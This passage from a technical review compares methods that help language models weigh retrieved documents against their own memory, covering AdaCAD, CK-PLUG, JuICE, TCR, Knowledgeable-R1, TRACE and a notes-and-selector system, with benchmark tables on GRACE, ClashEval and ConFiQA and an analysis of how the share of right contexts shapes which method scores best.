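| AdaCAD | 66.8 | 37.3 | −61.5 | 17.3 |
| GenRead | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 |

The plain reader is a single prompt that lets the model use both its memory and the retrieved context, or reply that it has insufficient information. GenRead has the model write its own background passage and ignores the retrieved context, so its score stays the same whatever is retrieved.

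AdaCAD had the highest score of any method tested on right contexts and one of the lowest on wrong ones. Applying the formula for S(π) to the first and third columns shows that AdaCAD beats the plain reader only when more than about 79% of contexts are right, and GenRead does so only when fewer than about 17% are. Wang and colleagues had tested AdaCAD mostly on passages known to contain the right answer, or on substituted names that they scored as correct, so their good results come from cases where π is close to 1.

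The clearest cases are the 267 questions that Llama answered correctly with no context, asked again with a wrong one:

| Outcome | Plain reader | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 19.9% | 47.9% | 69.7% |
| No answer | 68.2% | 40.8% | 17.6% |
| Right answer | 12.0% | 11.2% | 12.7% |

All three methods failed to give most of the answers the model knew. The plain reader usually abstained instead, while CAD and AdaCAD usually gave a wrong answer. When given the right contexts, AdaCAD answered 92.8% of the same questions correctly and the plain reader answered 81.1% correctly.

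Amplification of the context, which Pham Van and Tran blame for these errors, may not fully explain them. CAD amplified the context more strongly than AdaCAD, with a constant weight of 1 against a maximum of 0.69 in this version of AdaCAD, yet it made fewer errors. Both methods also used AdaCAD's question-answering prompts, while the plain reader's prompt explicitly offered the option of abstaining, so some of the gap between 19.9% and 69.7% may come from the prompt. Running AdaCAD's prompt with a weight of zero would separate the two effects. The plain reader was also cautious only with Llama. With a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it gave a wrong answer in 72.4% of such cases.

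GRACE also allows a direct check of AdaCAD's weight. When the context was wrong, the average weight at the answer's first token was 0.375 if Llama's own answer was right and 0.367 if that answer was wrong, which is well within the margin of error. For Qwen, both figures were 0.169. AdaCAD's score on wrong contexts fell from −38 in the third of cases with the smallest weights to −79 in the third with the largest, while the plain reader's score showed no clear trend. AdaCAD's trend disappeared when Pham Van and Tran averaged the weight over the whole answer instead of using only the first token.

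This check covers only part of the premise, because the context was wrong in both groups, while the proof also concerns conflicts in which the context is right and memory is wrong. Jiang and colleagues came closer to the needed comparison, using text passages to test several signals that a method could use to choose a source. Checking whether the document changed the model's top token was barely better than chance. Signals that compare the model's confidence with and without the document clearly outperformed a cut-off on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Unlike the divergence, these signals show whether the model is more confident with the document or without it.

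When the model's memory was right and the retrieved document was false, CAD and AdaCAD gave the right answer less than 3.5% of the time on each of the four main models Jiang and colleagues tested. Ordinary decoding did little better, at 1–5%, so the false document itself caused most of the errors.

### Unequal costs

The 50% threshold applies only when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when q is above L / (1 + L). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state such thresholds in their instructions, for example 90% with a penalty of 9 points. A question about a drug dose might need a threshold of 90% or higher.

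Abstaining can also carry a penalty, for example to account for the time someone must then spend finding the answer. If the penalty is c points, the threshold becomes (L − c) / (1 + L). With L = 1 and c = 0.1, the threshold is 45%, so the system in the worked example should give its memory answer, which is 47% likely to be correct, instead of abstaining.

Changing the penalties for errors moves the threshold, but the rest of the argument holds because each rule's score is still linear in π. In practice, it is hard to get probabilities accurate enough to compare with the threshold. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), a fixed break-even rule abstained on every ticket in seven tests of prompted language models, because their confidence scores were poor indicators of which answers were right.

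### Estimating π

Pham Van and Tran set π to its true value in their main comparison and leave estimating it from unlabeled questions to future work. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sets reliability by hand, giving peer-reviewed sources a weight of 0.95 and user-generated ones 0.40, and acknowledges that these weights are assumptions, not values learned from data. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) estimates reliability from agreement among sources. It starts with equal weights, takes a weighted vote on a set of factual questions, raises the weight of sources that agree with the result, and repeats. This needs no labeled answers, but it can go wrong if many sites copy the same mistake.

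A rough estimate of π may be enough, and checking 100 randomly chosen documents by hand gives one to within about ten percentage points. In the example with two rules, an error of that size matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of 0.62. Even then, choosing the wrong rule loses at most 0.13 points per question, because the two lines are close together near 0.62.

If π can't be estimated, a fixed rule is defensible. Schniter's notes describe the minimax rule, which has the best worst-case result. Among the three invented rules, that is following memory, which guarantees 0.2 whatever π is. But if the documents are in fact good, the developer gives up a lot for this guarantee, 0.37 points per question at a π of 0.9.

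### Settings that differ in more than π

The lines are straight only if settings differ in nothing but π. GRACE meets this condition by design, because its mixtures combine right and wrong versions of the same questions. Real settings usually differ in other ways too. A system's memory will probably be less reliable for questions about current office holders than for questions about history, whatever happens to π. If someone starts planting false pages, π falls, but the false pages also become more persuasive, which lowers S(0) for any rule that reads them. After either change, a developer would have to measure the lines again.

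Knowledge graphs are also an unusual kind of context because they contain short statements with no dates, authors or arguments. Many of GRACE's false facts are absurd, and "George Washington" is the false answer in 101 of the 675 wrong contexts. In ClashEval, models followed small errors more readily than large ones, so plausible mistakes could do more harm than GRACE's results suggest.

The pattern also appears in ordinary text. When Pham Van and Tran ran AdaCAD on ClashEval's web documents, it scored higher than the plain reader on the original pages (78.9 versus 75.3) but lower on the altered ones (−67.0 versus −55.0). The loss of correct memories also occurs outside graphs. In *When Context Misleads*, Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of the NQ-Swap questions correctly with no passage and 42.0% with a misleading one.

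## Trials of methods that can favour either source

Some methods can push a model toward either a retrieved document or its memory. With CK-PLUG and JuICE, a user or developer sets the direction, and so must already know which source deserves more trust. Other methods are meant to determine this for each question.

### CK-PLUG and confidence gain

CK-PLUG, which Bi, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Parameters vs. Context* (2025), works while the model generates text and needs no training. For each token, it compares the model's uncertainty with and without the document. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 bits when the model is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. The difference is the confidence gain:

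CG = H(without the document) − H(with the document)

A positive gain means the document made the model more certain. CK-PLUG treats a negative gain as a sign of conflict and leaves all other tokens unchanged. On Natural Questions, supporting passages clearly lowered entropy and contradicting ones tended to raise it, though contradiction had a weaker effect in two of the four models.

Where it detects a conflict, CK-PLUG gives each candidate token a new score. Here p_m is the token's probability without the document and p_c its probability with the document:

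score = α · log p_m + (1 − α) · (log p_c − log p_m)

The first part is the memory prediction, and the second is what the document added to it. With α = 1, only memory counts. With α = 0.5, the log p_m terms cancel, so the tokens rank as they do in ordinary decoding. Below 0.5, the method subtracts the memory prediction, as CAD does. With α = 1/3, the ranking is the same as CAD's at a strength of 1.

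On passages with false answers, raising α from 0 to 1 increased LLaMA3-8B's memorization ratio from 9.9% to 71.9%. Ordinary decoding gave 43.5%. The 42.1% listed as the baseline in the paper's abstract is the result at α = 0.5. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio ranged from 9.0% to 63.2%, with a baseline of 31.3%.

Confidence gain can miss a conflict when the document is convincing. In the invented Apple example, the headline changes the probabilities of Cook and Ternus from 73% and 27% to 12% and 88%. Entropy falls from 0.84 to 0.53 bits, so the gain is positive and CK-PLUG does nothing, even though the more likely answer has changed from Cook to Ternus. A weaker headline, giving Cook 38% and Ternus 62%, would raise entropy to 0.96 bits and trigger the method. This may be why LLaMA3-8B still gave the false answer in 22.5% of cases at α = 1, the setting at which every token CK-PLUG changes comes from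 memory alone.

CK-PLUG also has an automatic setting:

α = H(with the document) / [H(without the document) + H(with the document)]

Memory gets more weight when the document leaves the model less certain. But CK-PLUG only intervenes when entropy is higher with the document than without it, and α is then always above 0.5. With the threshold at zero, the automatic setting can therefore move a prediction toward memory but never further toward the document. With the weaker headline, α is 0.53 and the probability of Ternus falls from 62% to 54%.

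Bi and colleagues tested the automatic setting with four models on six ordinary retrieval tasks and described the gains as consistent. Most gains were below 2.5 points, though Llama-2-7B gained 6.4 on fact-checking. But each model lost between 0.3 and 1.4 points on one of the tasks.

### JuICE

Li and colleagues designed JuICE ("Just Run Twice") around their finding that an attention head can support memory in one prompt and context in another. It has two stages:

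1. **Select heads.** Using four examples that span several kinds of conflict, rescale one head's output at a time and measure the change in the probability of the desired answer. Discard any head that works against the chosen direction in any kind of conflict, and keep the best few, for example five.
2. **Run the model twice.** In the first run, save the outputs of these heads without changing anything. In the second, add scaled copies of the saved outputs to the same heads.

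The saved outputs come from an unaltered run, so they avoid the interference that Li and colleagues found when changing several components at once.

Li and colleagues tested steering toward memory on six sets of facts, such as capitals and book authors. JuICE beat instructions and removing attention heads in most tests, and could almost completely reverse the models' tendency to follow coherent false passages. They tested steering toward context on five datasets, including NQ-Swap, and again report better results than earlier methods.

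Lou and colleagues later compared JuICE and CK-PLUG with their own steering method. These are the NQ-Swap results for the two older methods, counting only responses that contained one of the two answers and not the other:

| Model | Memory answers: unsteered | CK-PLUG | JuICE | Context answers: unsteered | CK-PLUG | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 54.5% | 53.4% | 49.4% | 53.4% | 54.5% |
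| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 52.9% | 53.3% | 36.7% | 55.2% | 48.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% | 74.7% | 78.4% | 52.6% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% | 56.2% | 57.1% | 45.8% | 57.7% | 58.3% |

Both methods could shift every model towards either its memory or the retrieved text, but the size of the effect ranged from 4 to 46 points. Lou and colleagues credit both methods to the wrong papers in their table, which is a reason for some caution about the details.

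In all these tests, the researchers choose the right direction in advance. When Li and colleagues steer the model toward memory, they give it a false passage and count the true answer as correct. When they steer it toward context, they count the passage's answer as correct. In the Apple example, a developer would have to set JuICE to favour memory until the end of August and context from 1 September, which would require already knowing the answer.

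### Confidence as a guide

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, wanted models to answer correctly both when the document was right and when it was wrong, which they call situated faithfulness. They asked each question once with a right document and once with a wrong one, and their overall score is the average accuracy across the two. A model's memory limits this score, because a model given a wrong document can't be expected to answer questions it couldn't answer without any document. A model that knows 60% of the answers can therefore reach at most (100 + 60) / 2 = 80%. One of their datasets uses mistaken Reddit posts, which avoids the artificial wording of altered passages.

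These methods choose between the model's own answer and the document using the model's confidence in one or both. In the self-guided version, the prompt includes a warning that the document may be wrong, and the model reasons about which source to use. In the rule-based version, software estimates the model's confidence and applies a rule, such as keeping the memory answer if its probability is above 0.5. The self-guided version worked better for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with gains of 24.2 and 17.8 points over simply supplying the document, while the rule-based version worked better for Llama 3 8B.

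Huang, Chen and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of its own explanations, one preferred and one rejected. When the model's memory was wrong, they got the preferred explanation by giving it a correct document and asking it to explain why the document was right. They got the rejected one by falsely telling the model that its memory was right and asking it to justify that. When its memory was right, they preferred the explanation that supported its memory and rejected the one that supported the document. The training improved the model's performance by 8.9 points on average.

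These headline gains are averaged over equal numbers of true and false documents, which is equivalent to testing at π = 0.5. A method can raise this average by helping the model resist false documents, even if the model becomes less accurate with true ones.

Pham Van and Tran separately tested one of the rules, which keeps whichever answer has the higher token probability, on ClashEval. They scored it as on GRACE, by right answers minus wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it beat the plain reader on original pages (87.8 against 84.6) and altered ones (−65.1 against −71.7). With Llama-3.1-8B, it was slightly better on original pages but much worse on altered ones (−72.9 against −55.0). The plain reader's prompt let it decline to answer, which may account for part of the gap on altered pages.

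TCR, introduced in *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives the model three numerical estimates: how closely the document matches the question's topic, how factually consistent the two are, and whether the model can answer without help. Ye and colleagues trained two networks to produce the first two estimates, using Wikidata statements along with paraphrases, contradictions and unrelated sentences. They then trained 20 artificial tokens, placed before the prompt, so that the model would use the estimates.

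The third number seems to strongly influence which answer the model gives. The model replaced its memory answer with the document's in about 42% of cases when the number was below 0.3, compared with 4% when it was above 0.7. Ye and colleagues suggest trusting memory above 0.7, but a model can score high and still be wrong. In October 2026, for example, Claude Fable 5 would probably score high on a question about Apple's chief executive and wrongly answer Tim Cook.

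When given correct documents for trivia questions, Llama 3 8B recovered from gaps in its memory 69.2% of the time with TCR, up from 42.4% with ordinary prompting. TCR's results with wrong documents are unclear. According to the abstract, TCR reduced "misleading-context overrides" by 29.3 points, and the results table marks lower figures as better, but the figure for the same model and questions rises from 19.5% to 61.9%. Elsewhere, the paper treats a fall in this measure as harmful, so it may show how often the model resisted a false document. Even then, the improvement would be 42 points, not 29.3.

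### Learning from both kinds of error

Training can also teach a model to choose between its memory and retrieved text without computing a separate signal for each question. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better ones more probable. Its method, Knowledgeable-R1, rewards an answer only for being correct.

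The model answers each question several times with the document and several times without it. The method then puts both sets of answers into one pool and treats the memory answers as if the model had given them after reading the document. Within the pool, each answer has an advantage:

A = (its reward − the pool's average reward) / the pool's standard deviation

Suppose a false document makes all four answers that used it wrong, while four answers from memory are correct. With rewards of 0 and 1, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the memory answers have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Training then makes the memory answer more probable when that document is in the prompt. A standard version of this training would compare only the four answers that used the document, and the model would learn nothing from them because they all have a reward of 0.

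When the document is right and memory is wrong, the signs are reversed. Lin and colleagues reduce the penalty on memory answers in these cases by up to 99%. Documents are usually helpful in training, so the full penalty might lead the model to stop using its memory.

*Parameters vs. Context* by Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) shares only its main title with the CK-PLUG paper. Its method, TRACE, takes training examples from debates in which the model proposes answers, a larger model criticizes them, and a third model decides when to stop. The researchers label each question by whether memory, the document or both support the right answer, and drop it if neither does. They then train the model to give the right answers from the debate and avoid the wrong ones. The debate takes place only during training.

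Huang, Sun and colleagues tested both methods on questions from ConFiQA with right and wrong passages. These are the shares of exactly correct answers, averaged over three sets of questions:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: right passage | Llama-3.1-8B: wrong passage | Qwen2.5-7B: right passage | Qwen2.5-7B: wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in the prompt, no training | 67.8% | 21.4% | 68.8% | 10.9% |
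| CK-PLUG | 61.0% | 12.8% | 70.0% | 9.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.3% | 38.0% | 74.8% | 22.6% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 78.0% | 47.0% | 77.2% | 36.9% |
| TRACE | 89.3% | 46.2% | 89.6% | 41.4% |

All three kinds of training improved accuracy whether the retrieved passages were right or wrong, so teaching a model to resist false documents does not have to make it worse at using true ones. Several of the Qwen figures are identical to those in the Knowledgeable-R1 paper, so Huang, Sun and colleagues may have copied them instead of rerunning the methods.

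Choosing the right source more often explains only part of the improvement. Before specialized training, Llama answered about 32% of these questions correctly without a passage. After either kind of specialized training, it answered over 46% correctly with a wrong passage. Training must therefore have improved its answers in other ways, or the wrong passages must contain useful information. Both are possible, because many of the questions take several steps and a passage may be wrong about only one.

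TRACE also includes a training term that keeps the model from ending its answers too early, a problem unrelated to conflict. Without this term, the model sometimes gave "Consor" instead of "Consort of the United Kingdom", which exact matching counts as wrong. Removing the term lowered Qwen's average accuracy across right and wrong passages from 65.5% to 61.4%, while removing the debates lowered it only to 62.8%.

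These methods learn how far to trust documents from the mixture of right and wrong ones in training. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* found that earlier systems still applied the level of trust they had learned in training when they were tested. A model trained this way may also learn to recognize how researchers falsify passages. ConFiQA's false passages are made by software that swaps names, which may leave clues that aren't found in web pages with honest mistakes. TRACE did less well on questions that mix useful passages with distracting ones, scoring 31.2% with Llama on HotpotQA against 37.1% for Knowledgeable-R1.

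### Notes, a selector and a stated π

Pham Van and Tran built a system that estimates the reliability of each memory separately and lets the operator state π. It works in four steps:

1. **Write notes.** The model reads the question and the retrieved facts, then writes down what it knows about them as short statements. It does this six times. In one case, all six runs named Tinbergen as the adviser of Richard Dawkins, which is correct, while only one named Karl von Frisch as Tinbergen's adviser, which is false.
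2. **Rate the notes.** A small trained network estimates the probability that each note is true, using the number of runs that produced it and other features. Software turns the estimate into wording such as "I am confident" or "I am not sure".
3. **Report both sources.** The model reads the notes and the unedited context, and states what each source supports.
4. **Choose or abstain.** A second trained component, the selector, gives each candidate answer a probability of being right. The system gives the best one if its probability exceeds 50%.

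The selector learned from data in which a quarter of the contexts were right. If the operator states a different π, the system adjusts every answer that came from the context:

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit 0.25

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. If a context answer has a probability of 40%, raising π from 0.25 to 0.75 multiplies its odds by 9 and raises its probability to 86%. Lowering π from 0.25 to 0.1 instead divides the odds by 3 and lowers the probability to 18%. The formula leaves the probability of memory answers unchanged, although conflicting answers can't both be right. Pham Van and Tran acknowledge that this favours memory somewhat when π is high.

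The system scored 45.3 with Qwen on GRACE, where the same question appears with right, missing, wrong and competing facts. The best existing method scored 29.4. With Llama, the scores were 35.0 and 27.5. The largest gain was on wrong contexts, where Qwen's score rose from −63.9 with the plain reader to 17.9. Qwen's score on right contexts fell from 70.5 to 64.3.

The notes account for most of the gain. Without them, the scores fell to 23.6 and 20.6, no better than the plain reader overall. When Qwen knew the answer and the context was wrong, it gave the right answer 8.2% of the time as a plain reader and 67.0% with the notes. Having a model first write down what it remembers is evidently much more effective than just allowing it to use its memory, as the plain reader's prompt does.

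When Pham Van and Tran set π to the true share of right contexts, their system with Qwen beat the best existing method by 25.7 points when 10% of contexts were right and by 21.3 points when 50% were. The advantage almost disappeared as the share approached 100%. However, both of the system's trained components learned from other GRACE questions, while only one rival method used any, as worked examples in its prompt. The results are therefore best read as the system's performance on material similar to its training data.

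### CK-PLUG and TCR on other tests

CK-PLUG and TCR did worse on GRACE than their own papers would suggest. These are the results with Llama:

| Method | Right | Missing | Wrong | Competing | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 55.7 | 31.7 | −19.1 | 41.8 | 27.5 |
| CK-PLUG | 53.3 | 19.0 | −41.3 | 14.5 | 11.4 |
| TCR | 56.7 | 24.7 | −41.5 | 27.9 | 17.0 |
| Notes and selector | 57.6 | 37.6 | −4.1 | 48.9 | 35.0 |

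Differences in setup limit the comparison. The original studies scored correct answers or memorization ratios on text passages, while GRACE uses short facts from a database and subtracts a point for each wrong answer. The plain reader's prompt lets it abstain, but CK-PLUG ran with its standard question-and-answer prompt. Pham Van and Tran also had to retrain TCR because its developers had released neither the trained components nor the data. They fixed three faults in the code and generated some of the training data with Qwen instead of GPT-4o.

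On ClashEval's altered pages, CK-PLUG answered 86% of the questions and got 83% of those answers wrong. The plain reader answered 80% and got 84% of those wrong. Counting only right answers would put CK-PLUG slightly ahead, at about 15% of all questions against 13%, but its score was lower (−55.9 against −55.0) because it abstained less often.

Huang, Sun and colleagues counted only right answers and still found CK-PLUG worse than an ordinary prompt with Llama, so scoring doesn't explain everything. If they used the automatic setting, the cause is unlikely to be too much trust in the document, since that setting can't increase it. The prompt, the answer format or damage to the generated text is a more likely explanation. The poor GRACE result casts doubt on the idea that a developer can add the automatic setting to any system and expect better answers, but it doesn't refute the original finding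 that changing α by hand moves the memorization ratio.

### An external test

Pham Van and Tran fixed their system and hypotheses before testing the system on 10,942 ClashEval questions, 89% of them with altered pages. They kept π at 0.25, although the true share of original pages was about 0.11. With Llama, the system scored −29.1, which was 12.2 points higher than CK-PLUG and 25.6 higher than TCR. GenRead, which ignores the page, scored even higher, at −9.5, because it abstained on 62% of the questions and most of the pages were wrong.

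With Llama, the system outscored the plain reader on altered pages only because it answered less often. It answered 51% of the questions and got 88% of those wrong, a slightly higher error rate than the plain reader's. On original pages it scored 44.8, far below the plain reader's 75.3.

The system did better with Qwen, scoring −36.1 on altered pages, compared with −71.7 for the plain reader, and losing only about one point on original ones. Overall, it beat ten of the eleven other methods by 13 to 33 points and tied with Astute RAG, which has the model write down its own knowledge and combine it with the retrieved text. Astute RAG did slightly better on altered pages but scored 25 points lower on original ones.

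### A wrong π or a poor memory

A moderate error in π made little difference on GRACE's mixture of contexts, where the overall score varied by about two points in each model for π between 0.1 and 0.5. A large error had a much larger effect on ClashEval, where setting π to 0.99 lowered the score from −22.5 to −54.4 with Qwen and from −29.1 to −65.2 with Llama.

Setting π correctly doesn't help much if the selector's probabilities are wrong. On ClashEval with Llama, the selector gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. Setting π to its true value reduced the average calibration error only from 0.35 to 0.31, compared with 0.03–0.05 on GRACE. A bug also cut Llama's answers short, so that "Piqray | 300 MG" was reduced to the drug's name and lost the dose. The correct dose was then missing from the candidates, so the selector could not choose it at any value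 of π.

The system also can't help when the model has little useful knowledge. Qwen, answering from memory, got 60% of a set of yes/no questions about housing law wrong. The system scored 2.0 on them at π = 0.25 and 8.8 at 0.99, while the plain reader scored 11.4. The same test with Llama is not very informative, because Llama never began an answer with yes or no when given the plain reader's prompt.

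Outdated knowledge is more dangerous than missing knowledge, because a model can repeat it consistently. All six runs named the wrong adviser for Dawkins, and no signal from the model revealed the error. When the context was right, the system with Qwen scored 16.1 points below the plain reader on GRACE questions about organizations, including their chief executives. Claude Fable 5 might well write "Tim Cook" in all six sets of notes in October 2026. Pham Van and Tran recommend a π of 0.9 or more for facts that change, so an operator needs to set π by type of question as well as by source.

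### Extra model calls

The notes system makes about 12 model calls per question. With Qwen, it took 5.2 seconds and generated about 2,100 tokens, while the plain reader took 0.07 seconds and generated five. With Llama, the notes system took 6.3 seconds and the plain reader 0.27. Writing the notes once instead of six times cut the notes system's time to 3.7 seconds with Qwen and 5.3 with Llama. It also lowered the system's GRACE scores to 41.6 and 31.7, which were still higher than those of every other method compared.

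Other methods take less computation to run. CK-PLUG needs two predictions for every token, and JuICE runs the model twice. TCR kept 94% of normal generation speed in its developers' tests. Knowledgeable-R1 and TRACE add no model calls after training, but training can take a lot of computing power. Pham Van and Tran left Knowledgeable-R1 out of their comparison because it needs eight GPUs to train and has no released model.
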